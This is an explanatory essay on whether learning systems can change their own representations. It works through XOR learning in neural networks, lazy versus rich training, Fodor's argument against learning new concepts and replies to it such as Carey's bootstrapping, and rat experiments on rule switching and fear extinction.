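# Can learning systems change their own representations when these fail, and why it matters for deep learning

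## What is a representational frame, and what counts as changing one?

Representational change happens when a learner changes the terms it uses to describe its problem. Historians of science study it in theories, psychologists in children and adults, and computer scientists in artificial neural networks, the technology behind current language models. It matters in practice for AI because the way a network encodes its inputs limits what it can easily learn next, and because people who want to predict or supervise the network's behaviour often assume that the encoding will stay the same.

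Ptolemaic astronomers could keep adjusting the sizes and speeds of their circles without changing the variables in their models. Votsis recounts in *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations* that Kepler did change the variables. He replaced angular speed with the area that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out, and the circle with the ellipse, and a simple law followed. The question for machine learning is whether a network can also change its variables, or can only adjust parameters while its variables stay fixed.

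### How a neural network learns

An artificial neural network is a large formula made of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer gives the prediction, and the hidden layers between them compute intermediate quantities, which serve as the network's features. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, define features broadly, as measurable properties of the input that patterns of activity represent. An input's representation in a layer is the activity it produces there.

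Training sets the weights. The network makes predictions for examples whose answers are known, and a formula turns the differences between predictions and answers into one number, the training error. The mean squared error, for instance, is the average of the squared differences. Gradient descent then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and by how much, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces it. A training run repeats this process thousands or millions of times.

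No one specifies what a network's hidden units should compute. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate weight adjustments, sends error signals backwards from the output so that each hidden unit receives its share of the correction. *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (1986), the *Nature* article that made the method famous, distinguished it from earlier, simpler procedures by its ability to create useful new features.

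A "representational frame" here means the set of features and relations in which a learner describes its inputs, which determines the distinctions it can easily draw. The definition includes "easily" because a learner may be unable to draw a distinction that is fully present in the data. The term is not an established one, and the field's own vocabulary is unsettled. Votsis uses "feature" for a model's variables, often ones that people have chosen by hand. Stecher, in *From birth to loss of representations in artificial neural networks*, finds plenty of research on single processes such as abstraction and differentiation but no framework that joins them, and proposes a list of six processes, from building in primitives before training to deleting representations.

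### Two inputs and their product

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each take the value +1 or −1, with all four combinations occurring equally often. The target is their product, x₁x₂, which is +1 when the inputs agree and −1 when they differ. Apart from notation, this is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, a standard test case since Minsky and Papert analysed the limits of simple networks in 1969.

A model without hidden units predicts ax₁ + bx₂ + c. Neither input alone carries any information about the product, and the product averages zero, so when one multiplies out the squared error all the cross terms vanish:

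mean squared error = 1 + a² + b² + c²

The error is lowest at a = b = c = 0, where the model predicts zero for every input and the error is 1. Gradient descent converges to this point, and more data or longer training does not help. If we add the product as a third feature, with weight d, the error becomes (1 − d)² + a² + b² + c², which is 0 when d = 1 and a = b = c = 0.

In that calculation a person supplied the feature. A hidden layer can supply it instead. One ReLU unit, h = max(0, x₁ + x₂), is enough if the inputs also connect directly to the output:

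| x₁ | x₂ | h | 2h − x₁ − x₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Gradient descent can find units of this sort from a random start. Suppose a hidden unit computes max(0, ux₁ + vx₂), with u > v > 0, and has a positive weight to the output. It responds to (+1, +1) with u + v, to (+1, −1) with u − v, and to the other two patterns with zero. While all the weights are small, the network predicts roughly zero everywhere, so the output needs to go up on (+1, +1) and down on (+1, −1). A step that raises u + v and lowers u − v by the same amount leaves u unchanged and increases v. When v reaches u, the unit responds only when both inputs are +1. If the unit's outgoing weight is negative, v decreases instead and the unit becomes a detector for (+1, −1). Other starting values give detectors for the remaining two patterns. Adding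 the two detectors for equal pairs and subtracting the two for unequal pairs gives a result proportional to the product.

This usually works in practice. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained small networks on XOR hundreds of times. One network with a single hidden unit solved it after 558 sweeps through the four patterns. Only two runs failed, both in the same local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error. The output stayed at 0.5, halfway between the two answers, for two of the four patterns, and further training only enlarged the weights. A larger step size got the network out of this minimum.

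Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that the result holds at scale. Each input has d values of ±1, and the target is, up to sign, the product of two of them. When a two-layer ReLU network is trained by ordinary gradient methods, the hidden units at first evolve almost independently, and some of them line up with the relevant pair. The outgoing weights of those units then grow, which speeds up the growth of their incoming weights, until a small fraction of the units dominates the output. This takes a number of examples that grows like d, times logarithmic factors, while standard methods with fixed features need a number that grows like d². When d is 1,000, that means roughly a thousand examples instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Work on the problem continues in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*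 (2026), which analyses the training of both layers at once for inputs with unbounded Gaussian noise.

### Re-weighting, feature change and structural change

Re-weighting changes how much existing features count. Adjusting a, b and c in the model without hidden units is re-weighting, and it does not solve this problem. Feature change forms new features within an unchanged architecture, as when v rises to u and a unit that mixed two patterns becomes a detector for one. Structural change alters the space of possible models, for example by adding a hidden unit to the model that had none, which gradient steps on a, b and c cannot do.

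Some cases are harder to classify than these definitions suggest. The hidden-layer network could already express the product before training began. One philosophical argument starts from that observation and concludes that learners never acquire new concepts.

The other border, between re-weighting and feature change, causes more trouble in experiments, because the weights of a hidden layer can move while its features hardly change. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed this in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. While a network's weights stay close to their starting values, its output is approximately its initial output plus a sum with one term per weight: the change in that weight times the output's initial sensitivity to it. These sensitivities act as fixed features. If the network's output is scaled up enough, tiny changes in the weights can bring the error to near zero,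 and the approximation holds throughout training. This is called "lazy" training, the technical counterpart of re-weighting, and its opposite is called "rich" training.

Whether a network learns new features or only re-weights the ones it started with can depend on the size of its initial weights. Chizat and colleagues generated data from a network of three hidden units and trained larger networks to imitate it. Networks with small initial weights recovered the three original features, while those with large initial weights fitted the training data just as well without finding them. In a version with 100 inputs, the networks with large initial weights also made worse predictions on new data. Image-recognition networks lost accuracy when pushed into the lazy regime, where training only re-weights existing features, so re-weighting is unlikely to explain their success.

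So a feature is new only relative to the features a system starts with. A wide hidden layer with random weights already contains enough varied features to express x₁x₂ as a weighted sum, so such a network can solve the two-input problem just by re-weighting them. The disadvantage of only re-weighting appears when there are many inputs. With d inputs, it needs on the order of d² examples, while learning new features needs on the order of d.

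### Speed and cause

A change of any kind can be sudden or gradual. In the derivation above, every step is small, but the step size depends on the outgoing weight, which is growing. The useful weights therefore grow roughly exponentially, and the error stays near 1 for a long time before dropping fast. Someone who saw only the error curve might take this for sudden insight. The same puzzle arises in larger systems with grokking, in which a network's accuracy on unseen data rises rapidly long after it has fitted its training data. Re-weighting can also be abrupt if the step is big enough.

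Whether failure caused the change is a separate question. In a weak sense, error drives all gradient descent, since a perfect prediction produces no correction. But an expectation failure is a prediction error that persists or is too large to treat as noise. The model without hidden units has such an error. It stays at 1 forever and changes nothing, because the gradient is zero at a = b = c = 0. Nothing in the learning rule depends on how long the error has persisted, whereas a system that added a hidden unit whenever its error stopped falling would be responding to that persistence.

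Representations can also change without any failure. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, let a network's weights drift randomly among settings that solve its task equally well. The hidden activity changed continuously while the output stayed the same. Neuroscientists have reported similar drift in neural activity in several species whose behaviour was stable.

### What changes, and where

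Training makes lasting changes to a network's weights. When a language model is in use, its weights generally stay fixed, and the prompt changes only its temporary activity. A system that writes notes for itself, or programs that it later runs, can store a change outside the network.

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, sorts such cases by what the change affects. Koch separates the rules that govern behaviour, the mechanisms that modify those rules, and the criteria for judging whether a modification is an improvement. In the product example, the weights are the rules, gradient descent is the mechanism and the mean squared error is the criterion. A system may act without changing any of these, adjust a local rule, alter a control rule or its own way of learning, or revise the criterion. Koch knows of no uncontroversial example of an artificial system revising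 its own criterion. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites the code it uses to improve itself, keeps the selection criteria that people set for it.

Two further distinctions in the scheme prevent common confusions. The first concerns what counts as part of the system. If an engineer's training script updates a model's weights, the model has not modified itself, but the model and script together have. The second is between blind and reflexive changes. A change is reflexive if the system's representation of its own workings helps cause it, and blind otherwise. Gradient descent is blind even when its effects are deep.

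Koch's levels do not correspond to the three kinds of representational change. Learning the product creates a new feature but changes only a rule, because gradient descent and the squared error stay the same. A system could also change its learning procedure, which Koch classes as "structural", without enlarging the space of models it can reach.

### What would show that a frame has changed

A network can get better at a task without changing its representational frame. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, trained an image network on handwritten digits. It reached 99.1% accuracy on new images when every layer learned, and still reached 96.8% when the hidden layers were frozen at their random starting weights and only the last layer learned. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) makes a similar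 point about judging whether two items are the same or different. Given enough examples, a "lazy" network, whose hidden representations barely change during training, may succeed by using statistical differences between "same" and "different" pairs, without forming a representation of sameness.

A network's internal activity can also change without a change of frame. In a linear network, one can multiply the hidden layer by any invertible matrix and have the next layer reverse it. The representation is then different, but a weighted sum of the hidden units can still draw exactly the same distinctions, so for most purposes the frame is the same. Braun and colleagues demonstrated a similar freedom in a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits. They reshaped its hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted labels anywhere in the training set.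 Standard measures of similarity between representations are therefore a reliable guide to what networks compute only when something else, such as a need to tolerate noise in the weights, restricts which representations the networks can use.

Even a real change in features may not improve performance. Nam and colleagues wrote the correct label into the first ten pixels of each training image and a random label into the same pixels of each test image. The network trained in all its layers built its features around those pixels and generalised poorly, while the network trained only in its last layer kept using the whole image and did better.

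The evidence therefore has to show which distinctions have become easy. One test is to fit a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from internal activity, before and after training. In the product example, a linear probe's error never falls below 1 on the raw inputs but reaches 0 on the four learned detectors. The comparison with the untrained network is essential because a wide random layer might pass the test without any training. Another test is to retrain only the last layer on the original features with the same data, to see whether re-weighting them would have been enough. Chou and colleagues measure how few dimensions of activity are needed to separate a task's categories, and find that this tracks the degree of feature learning better than conventional measures do. Removing the supposed new feature should also impair the new ability, and the network should now need fewer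 examples to learn a second task that depends on the same feature.

Transfer also helps to distinguish a changed rule from a changed way of learning. Koch proposes that a local modification should change what the system has learned but leave how it learns roughly the same, whereas a change in the learning mechanism should show up in how it learns across several tasks. Showing that failure caused the change also requires a control run with the same architecture, amount of data and number of steps, in which the system's expectations hold. If the same features form in that run, the failure was not necessary for them to form.

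## Can a learner acquire concepts that its present representations cannot express?

A network with a hidden layer can express the product x₁x₂ before training, and training only has to find the right weights. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that all learning is like this. On his view, a learner can find out which of the concepts it can already express fits the evidence, but learning never increases its expressive power, which is the range of concepts or functions it can represent at all.

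### Fodor's argument

In a classic type of experiment, psychologists show people shapes of different colours and sizes and ask them to work out which ones are "daxes". Suppose a dax is anything small or red. A participant guesses that daxes are red, sees a small blue one, and tries "small or red" instead. To try that, the participant must already be able to think SMALL, RED and OR. The experiment has changed a belief about daxes without supplying any new means of thinking. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, use this case to explain the argument that Fodor gave in *The Language of Thought* (1975), which runs roughly as follows:

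1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and test them against evidence.
2. A learner has to state each hypothesis in concepts that it already has.
3. If some combination of those concepts expresses the target, the learner could already express it, and its expressive power has not grown.
4. If no combination expresses the target, the learner cannot state the right hypothesis, so it cannot test it.
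5. Learning therefore never increases expressive power.

This leaves open how many concepts people are born with. In 1981 Fodor added the empirical premise that almost all concepts with a single word of their own are primitive, meaning that no combination of other concepts defines them. His evidence was that philosophers and linguists had long failed to produce definitions that work. If DOG and CARBURETOR are primitive, nobody can learn them, so they must be innate, perhaps triggered by some experience. Fodor ended that essay by admitting "I am not convinced myself". Cain (2013), in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, sorts the critics by the premise they reject. Steven Pinker, for instance, denies that most single-word concepts lack structure, while others deny that all learning is hypothesis testing.

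By 2008 Fodor thought that the premise about definitions was unnecessary. He argued that anyone who can think of something as green or triangular already has the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, so even compound concepts are impossible to learn. He had already presented this version at a symposium transcribed in the Cognitive Science Society's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005). But he no longer concluded that concepts are innate. He suggested that people learn a stereotype and that a brain process that involves no reasoning then produces the concept.

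The 2008 version is the most sweeping and probably the weakest. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, describe a dancer who missed a class and watches the others perform a dance with eight figures. She corrects her picture of the sequence until only one figure is missing. When she spots it, she is already sure of the answer, and she puts the whole sequence together only after that. She did all her testing before she had the concept, so she did not need the concept to learn it. But the example does not answer the 1975 argument, the one that bears on machine learning, because she built the dance from moves she could already represent.

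### Bayesian learners and deep networks

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis h an initial probability and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(h | data) = P(data | h) × P(h) / P(data)

If a hypothesis has a prior probability P(h) of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the data are. Suppose the learner considers only rules of the form ax₁ + bx₂ + c, plus noise, and the true rule is the product x₁x₂. As data come in, it becomes more confident that a, b and c are all zero. It never gives the product any probability, because updating only redistributes probability among the hypotheses it started with.

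Rule and Piantadosi point out that deep networks are in the same position. The architecture determines which function each setting of the weights computes, and training selects a setting. A network with N weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2¹⁶ᴺ possible settings, so it can compute at most that many functions. Training doesn't change this set of functions, even when it changes the network's features.

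Adding a hidden unit enlarges the set of concepts a network can express, but if the system itself contains the rule for adding units, a defender of Fodor can count everything the rule could ever build as part of the original space. Sourabh Niyogi made this point at the Cognitive Science Society symposium. He distinguished the concepts available from the learner's current theory, which can grow in number, from those available from every theory it could ever reach, which are fixed. Alan Turing had noticed the puzzle in 1950. He asked how a learning machine's rules can change if they determine in advance how it will respond to any history, and answered that the rules that change are more modest and temporary. Whether a learner's structure has changed therefore always depends on what one counts as part of the learner.

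At the same symposium, Timothy Rogers presented work with James McClelland on a network that learned the properties of eight plants and animals. They then added three more sets of eight items. No two sets shared any input or output units, but the pattern of similarities among the items was the same in every set. The hidden layer came to place items with corresponding roles in this pattern close together, although they had no property in common. Rogers argued that the network had acquired a structure that does not reduce to the features it started with. That seems right, and the structure changes how the network will generalise. But the weights that produce it were among the possible settings from the beginning, so the result does not refute the 1975 argument. Earlier that day, Fodor had also denied that learned statistical clusters are concepts, because they do not combine properly; for example,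 one cannot get "brown cow" from a cluster for brown things and a cluster for cows. This is an objection to a theory of concepts, and the argument about expressive power does not depend on it.

### Learning to count

The psychologist Susan Carey rejects the argument's starting point. She explains in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014) that plenty of learning involves no hypotheses. Young indigo buntings find north by watching which part of the night sky stays still as the rest turns, and they store the pattern of stars around it. When experimenters made a planetarium sky turn around a different point, the birds later navigated by that one, without ever comparing alternatives. Rule and Piantadosi reply that the bird may already have a representation of north and merely fill in where north is. Carey agrees that evolution prepared that representation's role in advance.

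She thinks people add concepts almost as easily. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time can set up a new concept meaning "the same kind of thing as that". Cain argues, against a closely related account, that "the same kind" is too vague to pick out a concept. A child looking at a dog could mean domestic dogs or a biological kind that includes wolves and foxes, and nothing in the encounter determines which.

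Counting is Carey's main example because, she argues, nothing prepares a place for it. Infants can compare quantities approximately, without telling 10 from 11, and can keep track of up to three separate objects. Toddlers also pick up grammatical markers such as the plural. None of these represents exactly seven. Carey describes what happens next:

- Shortly after their second birthday, children learn to recite "one, two, three, four…" while pointing at things. The words have an order but hardly any meaning.
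- Over the next year and a half they learn what "one" means, then "two", "three" and "four", by matching each word to a remembered model of a small set.
- They notice that when they count three things, the last word they say is also their word for a set of that size.
- They line up the order of the words with the order of sets that grow by one object, and infer that the next word always means one more.

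"Seven" then gets its meaning from its place in the list. Carey calls this process Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

Critics say that the last step is circular. To infer that each word means one more than the word before, a child must be able to represent "one more". If she can, she already had the means to define seven; if she cannot, it is unclear what she inferred. Georges Rey similarly objects that children possess number concepts all along, and that bootstrapping only makes them usable in thought. Carey answers that in this sense a person possesses every concept that development could ever produce, which nobody disputes but which explains nothing. Her more interesting reply is that "one more" is at first present only in what the infant's object-tracking system does. The system adds an item to its model when another object appears, but the infant has no symbol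 for "one more" that she could use in a hypothesis until bootstrapping creates it.

In 2012, Piantadosi and colleagues published a computer model which shows that children could manage without this. The model started with general logic, recursion, the order of the count words and concepts for sets of one to four. After searching over 11,000 combinations, it found a rule that works: if the set has one member, answer "one"; otherwise remove a member, count the rest, and answer with the next count word. It also went through stages much like children's. Carey objects that nobody has shown that toddlers have such logical resources, and that the model would face a far larger search if its builders had not picked out 15 relevant primitives.

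Carey also cites Alex, an African grey parrot with about 30 years of training. Alex knew the number words up to six. He then learned "seven" and "eight" only as names for the printed digits, and how these digits were ordered relative to the others. Nobody had paired the new words with quantities, yet he named the first set of seven objects correctly and later got 11 of 12 comprehension questions right. It is hard to describe this learning as testing a hypothesis against examples. But Carey does not know how finely Alex could distinguish quantities, so he may have attached the new words to amounts he could already represent.

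The dispute is still open. Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, doubts that children learn integers the way Carey describes. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, accept that bootstrapping can create new primitives but think it is several processes. Carey says she would withdraw her claim about expressive power if infants turned out to have enough logic to define arithmetic. It is much easier to settle what an artificial network starts with, because its designers chose the architecture.

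### What a name is worth

Rule and Piantadosi accept that learning does not increase expressive power in principle. They argue that human minds are Turing-universal, meaning that with unlimited time and memory they could carry out any computation. If concepts are computations, such minds could already express every concept. Their evidence for universality is that people can learn and reason about systems that are themselves universal, such as programming languages. People may rely heavily on pencil and paper to do this, but that would not undermine Rule and Piantadosi's main point, which is that actual minds have very little memory.

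Their example comes from a model of word learning. A learner has the primitives CAUSE, GO and UP, and combines them to say that x lifts y when x causes y to go up:

LIFT(x, y) = CAUSE(x, GO(y, UP))

Suppose the learner can hold at most five symbols in mind at once, counting x and y as symbols. This definition just fits. A slightly more complex idea, that x gets z to lift y, does not fit until LIFT has a name:

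| Idea | In primitives | Symbols | Using LIFT | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x lifts y | CAUSE(x, GO(y, UP)) | 5 | LIFT(x, y) | 3 |
| x gets z to lift y | CAUSE(x, CAUSE(z, GO(y, UP))) | 7 | CAUSE(x, LIFT(z, y)) | 5 |

The name also shortens the search. With three primitives and three variables, there are 6⁷ = 279,936 strings of seven symbols, most of them meaningless. With LIFT added, there are 7⁵ = 16,807 strings of five. A learner that tries strings at random would therefore find the longer idea about 17 times sooner. But adding LIFT also makes ideas that have nothing to do with lifting harder to find, because it raises the number of five-symbol strings from 7,776 to 16,807. A learner therefore does better to name only what it will use again, and some program-writing systems build libraries of their own components on this principle.

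This is consistent with Fodor's conclusion about an unlimited mind, since one can always replace LIFT with its definition. He knew that memory limits could keep people from expressing some concepts, but he set those limits aside as theoretically uninteresting. The disagreement is over that choice. If memory limits are taken into account, learning one concept can make it possible to learn another, and the order of learning matters. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2024) describes a learner that stores and reuses earlier insights, and it predicts that the same evidence in a different order will lead to systematically different concepts. We would not expect this order effect in a learner that weighed every hypothesis at once.

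Rule and Piantadosi also answer the 1981 premise. The failure to define DOG in other words shows at most that DOG is not made of other concepts. It can still be made of smaller computations, just as a letter in a text file is made of bits rather than smaller letters. In a neural network, for example, a hidden unit may respond to something that no one can put into words, yet its weights and inputs define it exactly.

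### Having a concept by degrees

If every concept is available in principle, one needs another way to say that a person has some concepts and lacks others. Rule and Piantadosi propose to measure it:

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

T(c) is the total information needed to specify the concept c, and R(c) is the information that the learner must still extract from its surroundings to represent it. Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this with word processors that have the same expressive power and can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits. An ordinary one has to get nearly all of those bits from the typist. One with an unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters needs only their order, which takes log₂ 19! ≈ 57 bits because there are 19! possible orders. With a button for each of about 4,850 sentences, the order takes roughly 52,400 bits, so that program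 already contains about 91% of the information in the text. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94%, apparently because they used the natural logarithm.)

The measure can even be negative. Someone used to Newton's view of space and time may need more information to grasp relativity than it would take to specify the theory from scratch.

R(c) is useful for thinking about machine learning because it is closely related to how many examples a learner needs. Glasgow's result fits this, because a network that forms new features needs far fewer examples to learn the product than methods with fixed features do. But R(c) does not separate re-weighting from feature change. If evidence raises the probability of an existing hypothesis from 1/1,024 to 1/2, the information needed to pick it out falls from ten bits to one. Rule and Piantadosi count this as learning a concept, while Fodor would call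 it a change of belief. In a network, it could happen without any new feature. Rule and Piantadosi have shown that concept learning, in a broader sense than Fodor's, is common.

### Growing a space when the errors justify it

None of this says when a learner should enlarge its space. Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, proposes a rule based on description length, the idea that the best model is the one that gives the shortest combined description of itself and of the errors it leaves. Experiences are vectors, and the learner's concepts span a subspace S. The part of an experience that lies outside S is its residual. In the simplest version, the learner tries to minimise

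L = (sum of squared residual lengths) + λ × (number of dimensions of S)

where λ is the cost of one more dimension. It should add a dimension only if the residuals shrink by more than λ.

Suppose S contains only the horizontal axis, and the learner experiences (3, 4) and (1, 2). The residuals are the vertical parts, 4 and 2, whose squares add up to 20. Adding the vertical axis removes them, so the learner should add it if λ is below 20. If there are several directions to choose from, it should add the one that reduces the squared residuals most. With λ = 10, one experience of (1, 2) leaves a squared residual of 4, which is too small to justify a new axis, but three such experiences leave 12, which is enough. The space then grows in one step, although the evidence accumulated gradually. If the existing space fits perfectly, it never grows. This makes precise how an expectation failure can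 cause structural change.

The rule would fix the model that has no hidden units. The product x₁x₂ takes the values (+1, −1, −1, +1) over the four input patterns. This vector is orthogonal to the constant, to x₁ and to x₂, so all of it is residual, and its squared length is 4. If λ is below 4, the learner adds exactly the missing feature.

Amornbunchornvej says that the rule should separate structured failure from noise, but with a fixed λ it eventually stops doing so. Random noise with variance σ² in some direction outside S adds about σ² to the total with each experience, so after roughly λ/σ² experiences the learner will add a dimension for it. To prevent this, the penalty would have to grow with the amount of data. Fodor's difficulty also remains, because the subspace grows inside a larger, fixed space in which every experience already has coordinates. In the product example, that larger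 space has one dimension per input pattern, so the new "concept" is a list of four answers. The learner still has to find something like a hidden unit that computes those answers from the inputs. Amornbunchornvej offers the rule only as a condition that rational growth should meet, not as a learning algorithm or a description of language models.

### What a network can represent and what training can find

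Fodor's argument is correct about deep networks if a network's representations include everything it could express with any setting of its weights, but the argument predicts very little about these networks. The starting weights can determine whether a network solves XOR or gets stuck, and whether it learns new features or only re-weights old ones. The network's expressive power is the same in each case, so expressive power cannot explain the difference.

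The gap between what a network can represent and what it can learn can be very large. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, each +1 or −1 at random, and the target is the product of ten of them. Ten ReLU units are enough to represent the target, because the product depends only on the sum of the ten inputs. But there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten inputs from 1,000, and a partly correct choice does not help, because the product of any nine of the right inputs is uncorrelated with the target. When gradient descent starts from small random weights, its steps therefore barely reduce the error.

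A network that already had a feature for x₁x₂ would learn x₁x₂x₃ more easily, because it would only need to multiply that feature by x₃. It could build the product of ten inputs in nine such steps. A learned feature can therefore help a network as the name LIFT helps a learner with a short memory, provided that later training reuses the feature and does not overwrite it.

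## What do people, animals and small networks revise when an expectation fails?

A failed prediction shows that some part of a learner's model is wrong, but not which part. *Two pathways to resolve relational inconsistencies* (Barak and Loewenstein, 2024) gives the example of a scientist who has always found type B particles to be larger than type A particles, until a new technique indicates the opposite. The scientist can reverse the belief about the sizes, or keep it and reinterpret the measurements. Animals and small neural networks can also revise either their expectation or their interpretation of the evidence, depending on how large the surprise is and whether it comes all at once.

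### Rats that have to find a new rule

In a rule-switching experiment, an animal learns from rewards which action is correct, and then the experimenters change the rule without warning. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe, 2025) reviews these experiments. Animals often pick up a new rule within a few trials. Their performance tends to jump rather than climb steadily, and activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and decisions, changes rapidly at the same time. The review contrasts this fast learning with gradient descent, which can need billions of repetitions. The comparison is a little unfair to networks, because laboratory animals have usually practised the elements of a task in several stages beforehand, while a network often starts from random weights. It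 is a separate question whether small weight changes can also produce sudden jumps, as in human insight.

Durstewitz, Vittoz and colleagues recorded groups of prefrontal neurons while rats gave up a familiar rule and worked out another (*Abrupt transitions between prefrontal neural ensemble states accompany behavioral transitions*, 2010). The second rule was completely new to the rats, according to HealthDay (2010). Each rule had its own pattern of activity across the neurons. The change from one pattern to the other was often abrupt, and it came near the point when the rat caught on to the new rule after a period of trial and error.

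Karlsson and colleagues studied an earlier moment, when a rat stops trusting what it has learned. HHMI (2012), the medical institute that runs their laboratory, describes the task. A rat poked its nose into the middle of three holes and heard one of two tones, one for the left handle and one for the right. Pulling the wrong handle brought a time-out. Pulling the correct one brought food only some of the time, often on the left and rarely on the right. The rats soon stopped bothering with the right handle, and when they heard its tone they poked the middle hole again. Then the experimenters swapped the two probabilities. Since even a correct pull could go unrewarded, a rat could not tell from a single failure that anything had changed, and had to add up the evidence over many trials. For a while the rats carried on as before. When they began to try both handles, activity in the medial prefrontal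 cortex changed abruptly, and it stayed more variable while they explored.

The neural change may have begun gradually. The news service Inside Science reports that cells began to lose their steady firing patterns before the rats changed their behaviour, and that the whole network reset once enough cells had lost them. It is unclear whether the reset caused the exploration. Alla Karpova, who led the work, told HHMI that the best test would be to disturb the circuit and see whether the rats became more uncertain. She suspected that the neurotransmitter norepinephrine triggers the change.

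Abrupt changes in neural activity are weaker evidence of a new representation than they may seem. *Abrupt changes in the patterns and complexity of anterior cingulate cortex activity* points out that several statistical methods detect them, so they are not just a product of the method. But it also mentions that prefrontal activity switches within about a second when a rat in a maze reaches a food cup, where no rule has changed. The neural change is also not always abrupt. When mice learned to choose their response according to a sound, activity in a motor region changed suddenly, before their performance recovered. When they went back to repeating one response, the activity changed gradually and late.

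We can't tell from these results what kind of change took place. In Karlsson's task the tones and handles stayed the same and only their rewards changed, so re-weighting would have been enough. Better evidence for a change in representation comes from *Ventral Tegmental Area Dopamine Neural Activity Switches Simultaneously with Rule Representations*, in which rats ran along the same stretch of a maze under two different rules. Activity in the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, represented that stretch differently under each rule. Even so, a rat may be retrieving a representation it already has. Durstewitz and colleagues warn that learning a new rule and returning to an old one may involve different neural mechanisms, and that one often can't tell from the task which is involved.

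Missing rewards may lead a rat to drop an old rule, and successes may help it settle on a new one. Maggi, Peyrache and Humphries (2018), in *An ensemble code in medial prefrontal cortex links prior events to outcomes*, found that as rats learned the rules of a Y-shaped maze, a similar pattern of prefrontal activity recurred after rewarded choices. The pattern recurred reliably only shortly before the rats' performance jumped.

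### Why extinguished fear comes back

A rat that has heard a tone just before each of several electric shocks will freeze when it hears the tone again. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the freezing fades, which psychologists call extinction. The Rescorla–Wagner model, the classic account of such learning, represents the link between tone and shock by a single number, w. After each tone,

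w ← w + η(r − w)

where r is 1 if a shock follows and 0 if not, and η is the learning rate. With η = 0.2, ten tones without a shock reduce w from 1 to about 0.11. The model keeps no record that w was ever 1, so it predicts that the fear will stay low until the tone and the shock occur together again.

After extinction, the fear returns if a few weeks pass (spontaneous recovery), if the rat receives a shock without the tone (reinstatement), or if the tone sounds somewhere other than where extinction took place (renewal). Renewal occurs even in a place new to the animal, as *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* explains. Animals also relearn an extinguished response faster than they first learned it. Researchers usually conclude that extinction leaves the old link in place and adds a second meaning to the tone, "no shock", which suppresses the fear. The animal then uses the context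 to decide between the two meanings.

### Assigning a surprise to a new cause

This leaves open when an animal should form a second memory instead of correcting the first. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, propose that the animal groups its experiences by latent cause. A latent cause is a hidden state of the environment that would explain what the animal observes, such as a period in which tones bring shocks. Each cause k has its own link strength, wₖ, and the model alternates between two steps. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability qₖ that cause k produced the latest event, and it then changes each link in proportion to that probability:

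change in wₖ = η × qₖ × (r − wₖ)

Before the event, the model assigns higher probability to causes that have been active often and recently, and a small probability to a cause that has never occurred.

Suppose the old cause has a prior probability of 0.9 and a new one 0.1, and that the event has a likelihood of 0.5 under the new cause. If the event is mildly surprising, with a likelihood of 0.3 under the old cause, then

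P(new cause) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.05 / 0.32 ≈ 0.16

If its likelihood under the old cause is only 0.02, then

P(new cause) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.05 / 0.068 ≈ 0.74

A bigger surprise can therefore change the old memory less. Suppose the prediction error, r − wₖ, is 0.5 in size in the mild case and 1 in the extreme case. The old cause has a probability of 0.84 in the mild case, so its link changes in proportion to 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.42. In the extreme case its probability is 0.26, so the link changes in proportion to 0.26 × 1 = 0.26. Very small errors also change little, because there is little to correct. Gershman and colleagues call the range in between a "sweet spot", where errors are large enough to weaken the old memory but too small to suggest a new cause.

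The persistence of errors matters as well as their size. If several mildly surprising events in a row share one cause, their likelihoods multiply. If a new cause has a prior probability of 0.1 and gives each event a likelihood of 0.5, while the old cause has a prior of 0.9 and gives each event a likelihood of 0.3, then after five events the new cause has a probability of about 0.59 (0.1 × 0.5⁵ against 0.9 × 0.3⁵). Ordinary extinction works this way. At first the animal weakens the old link, but as errors accumulate it assigns the trials without the expected outcome to a new cause, which largely protects the old link from further weakening.

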